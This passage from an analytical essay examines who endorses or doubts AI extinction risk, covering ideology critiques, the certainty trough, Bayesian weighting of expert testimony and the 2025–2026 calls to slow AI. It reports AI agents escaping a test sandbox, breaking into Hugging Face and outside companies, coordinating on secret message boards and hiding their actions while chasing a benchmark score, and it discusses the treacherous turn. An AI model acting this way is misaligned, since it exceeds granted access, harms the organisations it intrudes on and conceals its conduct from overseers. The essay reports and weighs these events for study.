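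The AI Impacts surveys are better evidence about how widespread the worry is, because respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave similar estimates to the others. Most of these people can't have been committed members of the community. Some may have picked up its ideas from the news, as Ahmed and colleagues would expect, but they had no job or friendship that depended on agreeing. Turing, Wiener and Good also warned about the dangers of AI decades before any such community existed.

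Members of the community can reasonably reply that people who think a neglected problem is important will look for each other, raise money and recruit students, whether they are right or wrong. Universities gave little support to research on existential risk from AI in the 2000s, so those who wanted to do it had to build their own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that they escaped academia's baggage this way but may also have lost some of its strengths.

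Prize competitions provide some evidence that the community rewards dissent and doesn't only reinforce its own beliefs. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, one of the community's main funders, offered prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI risk. One of the six winning essays argued that AI is, by default, less than 1% likely to end up deceiving its makers about its goals, and another argued that AI trained to imitate people probably isn't an existential threat. However, the judges and most of the entrants knew the community's arguments well, so the contest did little to bring in outsiders who reject the community's whole approach.

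*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which Ahmed and colleagues had noted. Members who judge a claim by who made it can all repeat the same mistake. The paper proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of tests designed to break their systems, so that outsiders can check the work. This would help more with experiments than with long-range forecasts, which nobody can check yet.

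*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts who thought that safety and ethics researchers had compatible goals and that the main obstacle was finding the right people in the other field. One of them still felt that safety dominated a conference meant for both fields, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

### The critique of the movement's ideology

"The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper by Gebru and Torres in the same issue of First Monday, traces the interest in AGI to older ideas. They coined the acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will transform human beings or carry their descendants into space. Rationalism, the movement Yudkowsky founded, is about reasoning better, and effective altruism is about doing as much good as possible.

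Gebru and Torres read the seven movements' writings, journalists' investigations of their finances, and histories of eugenics. They argue that the movements have common roots in twentieth-century eugenics, overlapping membership, and a shared belief that the future holds either paradise or apocalypse. They also find discriminatory attitudes in the community, such as a preoccupation with IQ. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's institute, DAIR, states that these attitudes have led to AI systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power.

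Torres belonged to the movement for ten years and warns that its members use familiar words in unusual ways. For some longtermist writers, an existential catastrophe includes any future in which people fail to develop into something greater. Some also count our descendants as part of humanity even if they are no longer human, so they could say humanity had survived after *Homo sapiens* disappeared. An ordinary reader who agrees that extinction must be prevented may not know about these meanings. But the one-sentence statement of 2023 used the plain word "extinction", and a person can sign it without wanting to colonize space.

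Ozy Brennan replied to Gebru and Torres in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine that grew out of effective altruism. Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, for example that the human mind is not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. But Brennan denies that the seven movements form one ideology. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also argues that every social movement raises funds, talks to officials and advises people on how to deal with journalists.

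Brennan thinks the real dispute with Torres is about facts. Whatever their philosophy, people who expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry more about it than about climate change, and people who don't will have the opposite priorities. Longtermists could also give climate change more attention than other people, since Toby Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that it causes extinction.

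The shared ideology can't explain who endorses the concern. Gebru and Torres place both Yudkowsky and Andreessen in the bundle, but Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Torres, who rejects the ideology, also supports a moratorium on AI research. Torres's history of the ideology may help explain why some very rich people set out to build AGI and describe it in such extreme terms. But the history of eugenics does not help to answer whether a badly aligned system would resist being switched off.

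### Engineers, philosophers and the certainty trough

Researchers also learn from their disciplines what counts as a good reason to worry. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, described two approaches in a 2022 series of blog posts called "More Is Different for AI". People who take the engineering approach start from existing systems and look for faults that are already serious or likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach imagine very advanced systems and reason about what they would do, even if nothing similar exists yet. Engineers tend to find the philosophers confused and ungrounded, while philosophers tend to think that most engineering work misses the long-term problem.

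Steinhardt thought that both approaches were useful, but that most machine-learning researchers underrated the philosophical one. His title comes from an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt argued that a neural network can gain new abilities as it grows, much as a large number of water molecules are wet together although a single one is not. He concluded that a researcher who studies only present systems will miss some of the dangers. He also thought that people can learn a surprising amount about later systems from experiments on present ones.

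In 1939, the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi both thought a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and Fermi put the chance at about 10%. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while he himself thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio uses the story to distinguish a scientist's caution about claiming more than the evidence supports from a decision-maker's caution about waiting for proof of a disaster. Researchers who apply scientific caution to policy debates may therefore sound unworried even if they think the danger is possible.

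Steinhardt's contrast fits many of the people in this dispute. LeCun reasons from how engineers made aircraft safe, while Bostrom reasons about machines that nobody has built. It doesn't fit Thorstad, a philosopher who asks for more evidence, or Hinton, who spent his career making neural networks work. The two cultures have also moved closer together. Bostrom and Yudkowsky shaped the early field, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Steinhardt wrote with Amodei and others, turned part of their worry into five technical problems. One was how to stop a system from collecting its reward without doing the intended task. If disciplinary culture is a major cause of skepticism, engineers should become more worried as experiments show more such failures, and philosophical arguments alone should affect them less.

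The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found another way that people's position affects their certainty. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he studied the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles and asked people how sure they were that a missile would land close to its target. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts, because they knew how many assumptions the figures depended on. Officials and officers who were committed to the missiles but didn't produce the figures were the most confident. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons, such as bombers, also had serious doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory, the confident people form a dip in the middle, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

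AI fits this pattern only on the question of whether developers can keep control of advanced systems. Hinton and Bengio, who have first-hand knowledge of neural networks, say that nobody knows how to guarantee it. Investors such as Andreessen depend on the technology without producing the knowledge behind it, but express much more confidence. Gebru is further from the technology's development and distrusts what the companies say about safety. The pattern doesn't hold on the question of how capable AI will become, because Hinton and Bengio are among those who expect the most. Gebru doubts that language models will ever become minds, and she treats this as a reason to dismiss talk of extinction. Doubt about AI can therefore make a person either more or less worried, whereas doubt about the missiles in MacKenzie's study always meant doubt that they would work as promised.

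LeCun only partly fits the trough. He distrusts language models and is building a different kind of system, much as the supporters of bombers distrusted missiles. But he is also an expert who builds AI, and he is confident that engineers can make machines like his own safe. The trough would predict more doubt from someone who knows the details so well. A fair test would be to ask many people at different distances from AI research how sure they are about each claim, instead of sorting a few famous people after learning what they think.

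### How much testimony is worth

A belief can have a social cause and still be true. A student may accept evolution because her friends do, and a tobacco company may have a commercial reason to report accurately that a rival's cigarettes are harmful. Evidence that endorsers belong to a network, or that skeptics draw salaries from AI companies, therefore doesn't show that either side is wrong about AI. The four steps of the existential-risk argument still have to be judged on their merits.

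Social causes matter when somebody relies on an expert's word instead of checking the argument. An expert's statement supports a claim only if the expert would be more likely to make it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that an executive with something to sell would issue a warning 80% of the time if the risk were serious and 70% of the time if it were not. The ratio is only 1.14, so the warning is very weak evidence. If a professor with nothing to gain would warn 60% of the time if the risk were serious and 20% if it were not, the ratio is 3. A statement that requires a sacrifice, as Kokotajlo's refusal might have, deserves still more weight, at least as evidence of sincerity, though a sincere speaker can still have poor judgement.

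The number of endorsers can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is serious, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ten scientists then sign a statement that it is. They formed their views independently, and each was 1.5 times as likely to sign if the risk is serious as if it is not. The reader should multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times:

1/9 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.4, or a probability of about 87%

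Now suppose that only one scientist examined the question, and nine colleagues signed because they respect that person and would have done so in either case. Their signatures add nothing:

1/9 × 1.5 ≈ 0.17, or a probability of about 14%

The two lists look identical in a newspaper. Most real lists fall between these extremes, because followers often check at least part of the reasoning. Suppose each of the nine was certain to sign if the risk is serious, but had a 10% chance of noticing a flaw and refusing if it is not. The probability then rises to about 30%. People who have never met are still not fully independent if they all rely on the same argument or were all impressed by the same chatbot.

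The leading endorsers have influenced each other. Bengio learned part of the case from Russell's book and cites Hinton's Cambridge lecture on the advantages of digital machines. He also thanks Krueger at the end of his essay on psychology. Hinton lowered his public estimate of the risk towards those of people he respects. Their endorsements should therefore count for less than four independent judgments, but for more than one, because Bengio tested ChatGPT himself and Hinton's view of digital learning came from his own research.

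Social influence can affect when people speak without changing what they believe. In Granovetter's model, all ten researchers were already worried and were only waiting for somebody else to go first. If they had reached their views separately, their signatures would count as ten independent judgements, even though they signed one after another after a famous person. Imitation could produce the same order of signatures, so somebody would have to ask them when and why they began to worry, and compare their answers with anything they wrote or said earlier.

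The same discount applies to skeptics. Many AI researchers have barely considered existential risk, and some of them may be unworried because their teachers and colleagues are. A thousand people who adopt their field's usual attitude add little to the judgement of the few who worked through the arguments and rejected them. LeCun, Mitchell, and Narayanan and Kapoor reach reassuring conclusions from premises that partly contradict each other, so they probably didn't simply copy one another, but they also can't all be right about why there is no need to worry.

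## From endorsing concern to asking for a slowdown, 2025 to December 2026

The 2023 extinction statement united so many people partly because it asked for no particular action. From September 2025, endorsers asked for much more. Some wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and in 2026 people inside the leading companies began asking for ways to slow AI research. A person can want more time for safety work without expecting everyone to die. One Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction above 10% and kept working at the company.

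### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

This is a much stronger claim than most endorsers make. A person who multiplies the probabilities of the four steps in the existential-risk argument must give each step almost 99% to reach a 95% chance of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid that difficulty by treating disaster as the default outcome of building such a machine.

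Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends most on their account of how an AI gets its goals. Developers adjust a neural network's weights until it behaves well, rather than writing goals into it, and whatever goals produce that behaviour can survive the process. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who liked the taste of energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Nobody could easily have predicted that from the way selection worked, and they argue that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would want once it had new options.

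Critics can answer that natural selection had no foresight, whereas developers can test a system for bad tendencies and retrain it. That is an advantage if the tests reveal those tendencies. Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals that matter will become visible only when a system is strong enough to act on them, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

They want an international treaty that stops the work everywhere, limits who may own large numbers of advanced chips, and lets governments use force as a last resort to enforce it. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, however, Soares describes alignment as an engineering problem that people can solve if they have enough time, which the halt is meant to provide.

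### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) on 22 October. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in".

The pause letter had asked for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. The new prohibition had no end date, but it covered only machines that nobody had yet built, so companies could keep improving ordinary AI products. Extinction came last in the introduction's list of concerns, after economic obsolescence, disempowerment, the loss of freedom and dignity, and threats to national security.

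AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories on the first day. The Future of Life Institute later claimed almost 65,000, but members of the public could sign too, so the total doesn't measure expert opinion. The named signatories came from unusually different places:

- The scientists included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, and eight of the signatories were Nobel laureates.
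- Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, signed, as did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. So did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, Mike Mullen, a former head of the US armed forces, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.
- The entertainers included Stephen Fry, Kate Bush, Grimes and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Prince Harry and Meghan signed as well, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).
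- Religious leaders also signed, and the Center for AI Safety considered the whole group the broadest ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement of 2023, and Musk had signed the pause letter, but none of them signed this one. According to its introduction, many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, so they would have been asking governments to forbid their own plans. Emad Mostaque signed, as he had in 2023, and so did some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

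Russell denied that the proposal was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast (2025). He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Drug regulators similarly forbid companies to sell a medicine until trials show it is safe. But regulators have a procedure for deciding when the trials are good enough, whereas the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree. Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award, still disagree about the danger after years of public argument. If "broad consensus" requires people like Yudkowsky to be satisfied, the prohibition could last indefinitely.

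### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the company had made them less likely to refuse such work and set them to score as well as possible on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models got out of the sealed test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get data that would help them.

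Outside investigators reported in August that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on secret message boards they had built, and had tried to cover up what they did. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had broken into outside companies, four in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's.

Both sides found support in these events. Soares called the first break-in "a warning shot" in WTOP News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" and feared that later swarms would hide their tracks better. She was giving her impression of how close it came to a takeover, not the probability of one, and the figure depends on the assumption that the remaining half is no harder than the first.

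Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue". She said the agents were doing a task with access that people had given them, and she blamed faulty rewards and poor understanding of what a sandbox can do. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told WTOP News that the same abilities help defenders analyse threats and protect their systems. He also said that a story about dangerous technology is useful to a company that needs to raise money.

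Khlaaf and Soares disagree more about how to describe the facts than about the facts themselves. Both accept that the agents pursued a score by means that nobody wanted. This behavior is evidence for the second step of the existential-risk argument. It also gives some support to the third, because the agents were not told to seek internet access or stolen credentials but sought them because they were useful. The break-ins are weak evidence for the fourth step, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion.

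### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The Next Web covered the launch under the headline *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence; and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

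The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. One of their main worries was AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement.

The employees' open letter makes a modest request. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, strongly endorsed it but stressed that it would prepare for future coordination and would not change the pace of development now. A researcher could sign because tools for pacing development might be needed one day, without wanting to use them yet. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees read the letter and declined to sign. Once a company's chief executive has signed, its employees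 risk little by signing too.

The employees' reason for going to the government was that no company can slow down safely on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard example from game theory to describe their position. Suppose that two companies can each race or slow down, and that they value the results as follows, with company A's score first:

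| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

People who want a slowdown care so much about verification because an agreement helps only if somebody can check it. Suppose a party gains 1 by cheating and loses 4 if inspectors catch it, which happens with probability q. The average loss is 4q, so cheating stops being worthwhile when q is above 25%.

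The scores are invented, and they assume that winning the race is worth something. A company nearly certain that its own superintelligence would kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first. The dilemma therefore describes companies that consider the danger serious but think they would probably survive winning, which is roughly what their leaders say. Any company can also use the dilemma as a convenient reason not to slow down until its rivals have agreed to. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

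### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" that January, Amodei had warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But he also criticised what he called doomerism, complaining that some worried people had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

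On 12 September, Amodei (2026) himself asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a more capable swarm with the same bad tendencies could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

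Anyone will be able to check that last forecast by September 2027. It concerns a very expensive disaster, not the end of humanity, though he expected the possible damage to keep growing after that if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the access that its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
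2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. None of the steps would stop companies from training models. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and hoped to gain a year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability.

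He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He thought the important question was how people would have used the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He wrote that present models do show the failures that researchers need to study.

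This is a reasonable argument about research, but a pause has other uses. The 2023 signatories also wanted time to agree on safety rules, and governments could have used a pause to set up the inspections that Amodei now wants. His reasoning could also justify putting off a pause indefinitely, because next year's models will always be better to study than this year's. He avoids that conclusion by arguing that today's models are already good enough.

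### How other company heads responded

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", and Musk posted "Dario is right". Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* reproduces all three replies. It also quotes a spokesperson for Amazon, who denied that there was a choice between progress and safety. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and did not support an industry-wide slowdown.

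In their replies, the company heads committed to less than the headlines suggested. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could keep new abilities from the public.

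Holding back finished products would do little to address either of Amodei's reasons. AI speeds up AI research inside the companies whether or not customers can use the newest model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during an internal test at OpenAI included a model the company had not released.

Academic endorsers and company scientists were also working together by then. Hinton briefed Congress, and on 28 September he and Bengio published a paper with Pachocki, Clark and others. Hinton and Bengio had called for a prohibition on superintelligence, while Pachocki and Clark had asked the government only for the means to control the pace of AI development. The joint paper shows that the two groups can cooperate, but not that they agree on a remedy.

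That November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced systems. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build such AI first, that its benefits would be great, and that people could build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely.

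Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei, wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would notice if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also asked whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. The question is useful because it separates Amodei's first reason from the other two. If he would still refuse, competition with China is not why he considers a pause undesirable. Mowshowitz added that the promise of employee-like access had "not entirely survived contact with reality", since even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect.

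### Claims about extinction

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic the week before Amodei's September essay. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction by AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

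Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away, while Hubinger's decade runs until 2036. The newspaper's summary wrongly attached Hubinger's figure to "this decade". Coxon also gave no probability, and "could kill us all" is compatible with a very small one. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had estimated only a 0.3% chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity by 2030.

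Anthropic warned in a leaked draft of its share prospectus that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). The warning is weaker evidence of belief than it looks, because companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, knowing that investors may sue over one they left out.

The main appeals since 2025 combine the two kinds of claim in different ways:

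| Source | What it says about the danger | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone | A worldwide halt |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Extinction is the last of several concerns | A ban until scientists and the public agree |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated research could outrun control | Tools for controlling the pace |
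| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | No specific measure |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Catastrophic damage is possible, perhaps within a year | Slower progress, with outside checks |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The risks can become very small with the right choices | A law that includes speed limits |

Hubinger gave the second-highest probability of extinction in the table, after the book's near-certainty, but he attached no demand to it. Amodei wants a law to control the whole industry and thinks careful companies can make the danger very small. Listing both men simply as worried about AI would obscure this difference.

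### Those who still disagree

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejected the warnings in a CBS interview that September. He put the chance that the world would end in 2030 at "0 per cent", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*. He thought companies should develop AI as fast as they can but never sell unsafe products.

Huang probably meant that the chance is too small to matter, since no evidence could change a literal 0% (zero multiplied by anything is still zero). He was also answering Coxon's date, not Hubinger's, and a 0% chance by 2030 does not contradict a 10% chance by 2036. His position on products is harder to reconcile with the summer's events, because the agents did their damage before OpenAI began selling the newest of them.

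Huang suspected the motives of those who disagreed with him. "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons," he said (Hong, 2026). He suggested to CBS that executives who call for a slowdown want to limit their legal liability. He said they were "actually not asking for more laws" but for relief from existing ones.

Amodei's November essay took the opposite position from the one Huang suspected. He wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability, that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies", and that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. This is only a partial test of Huang's charge, because Amodei published the essay two months after the accusation and spoke only for Anthropic. But Huang has a point about a different kind of law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition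 law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, so the companies would need permission to slow down together.

Mark Zuckerberg also thinks the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down. A single company can still delay a model it's worried about without a treaty or exemption. But such delays don't solve the dilemma the employees described, because a rival can use the delay to get ahead.

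President Trump has dismissed the warnings and backed the AI boom, and he phoned Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. But his government has delayed some models. In June Trump signed an order that lets officials examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, and export controls had already kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks. Officials treated these as matters of national security, which a government can take seriously without accepting the claim that AI could cause human extinction.

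Oren Etzioni, whose 2016 poll had found that few AAAI fellows expected superintelligence soon, debated Max Tegmark in October. Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, wrote that they disagreed about whether the summer's breakout was rogue AI or human error. He blames human error and has compared the agents to an escaped virus. Like Khlaaf and LeCun, he thus places responsibility on the people who failed to contain them. The comparison is less reassuring than he may intend, because a virus has no intentions either and can still do enormous harm once it escapes. He and Tegmark agreed that self-regulation by companies won't work and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

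Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the RAND Corporation, doubts the forecasts of extinction. The Los Angeles Times quotes his view that they are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined three ways AI might wipe out humanity: nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule out extinction, but found that every route required human action and that an actor would have to overcome major obstacles.

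This is more useful than arguing about percentages, since specialists in weapons and disease can check each route. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a critic of today's AI methods, similarly complains that most insiders who expect extinction know little about the fields it would supposedly come from. An endorser can answer that a superintelligence might find a route no specialist has considered. That may be true, but, as Vermeer complains, nobody can test it.

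### Who changed their minds

No prominent skeptic seems to have joined the endorsers because of the break-ins. Marcus came closest to conceding. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but called Coxon's account of the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)". Etzioni supported outside regulation, but he had already proposed legal rules for AI in 2017. LeCun and Mitchell kept their earlier views.

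Huang moved the other way. In August he said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). That is consistent with his later "0%" remark, because it was only advice to companies that felt they were losing control. But by September he was much less sympathetic to people who wanted to slow down.

The clearest changes were among people who had already been worried or had no firm opinion. Amodei accepted the danger in 2023 but rejected a pause. In 2026 he still rejected a pause but wanted a slowdown, citing the attack on Hugging Face as a reason. The DT Next columnist met Soares in May and decided not to write about his argument because it seemed premature at best and scaremongering at worst, but did write about it after the break-ins.

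One would expect this pattern if people disagree about what an event shows, as well as how likely it was. Suppose two people both put the risk at 1%. One thinks agents would be 90% likely to break out of a test if AI is going to become uncontrollable, but only 20% likely if it is not. Seeing a breakout multiplies that person's odds by 4.5 and raises the estimate to about 4%. The other thinks careless companies build insecure sandboxes whether or not AI is going to become uncontrollable, and puts the two probabilities at 90% and 80%. That person's odds rise by only an eighth, so the estimate stays close to 1%.

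LeCun, Khlaaf and Etzioni reason like the second person. Even if they are right about the sandbox, they still have to explain what would persuade them that the problem is larger. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had named such a test in advance: whether an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The July agents passed part of that test by gaining access nobody had given them and trying to hide what they had done, but they did not show that they could survive a determined effort to switch them off.

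The reactions also only partly support the idea that engineers worry more about observed failures than about philosophical arguments. Amodei and many of the employees who signed the letter fit it, since they cite events and trends they have seen for themselves. Security specialists do not fit it, since they thought the incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic, according to *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026). They have spent their careers on intrusions that did not lead to catastrophe, so another one is ordinary to them, even if an AI system carried it out.

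Money explains part of the division over pace. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, so Huang's opinion matches his financial interest. Philip Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, took the opposite view of who benefits, calling extinction by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* answers that kind of charge by arguing that warnings are terrible marketing, because they encourage politicians to halt data centres just as OpenAI and Anthropic need to grow and sell shares.

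That reply is stronger for Coxon and Hubinger than for Amodei. A coordinated slowdown would bind his rivals too, and he argued that it would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company could therefore support one out of both conviction and self-interest. Slowing down without its rivals would be much better evidence of conviction, and by early December none of the leading companies had promised to do that for as long as safety required.
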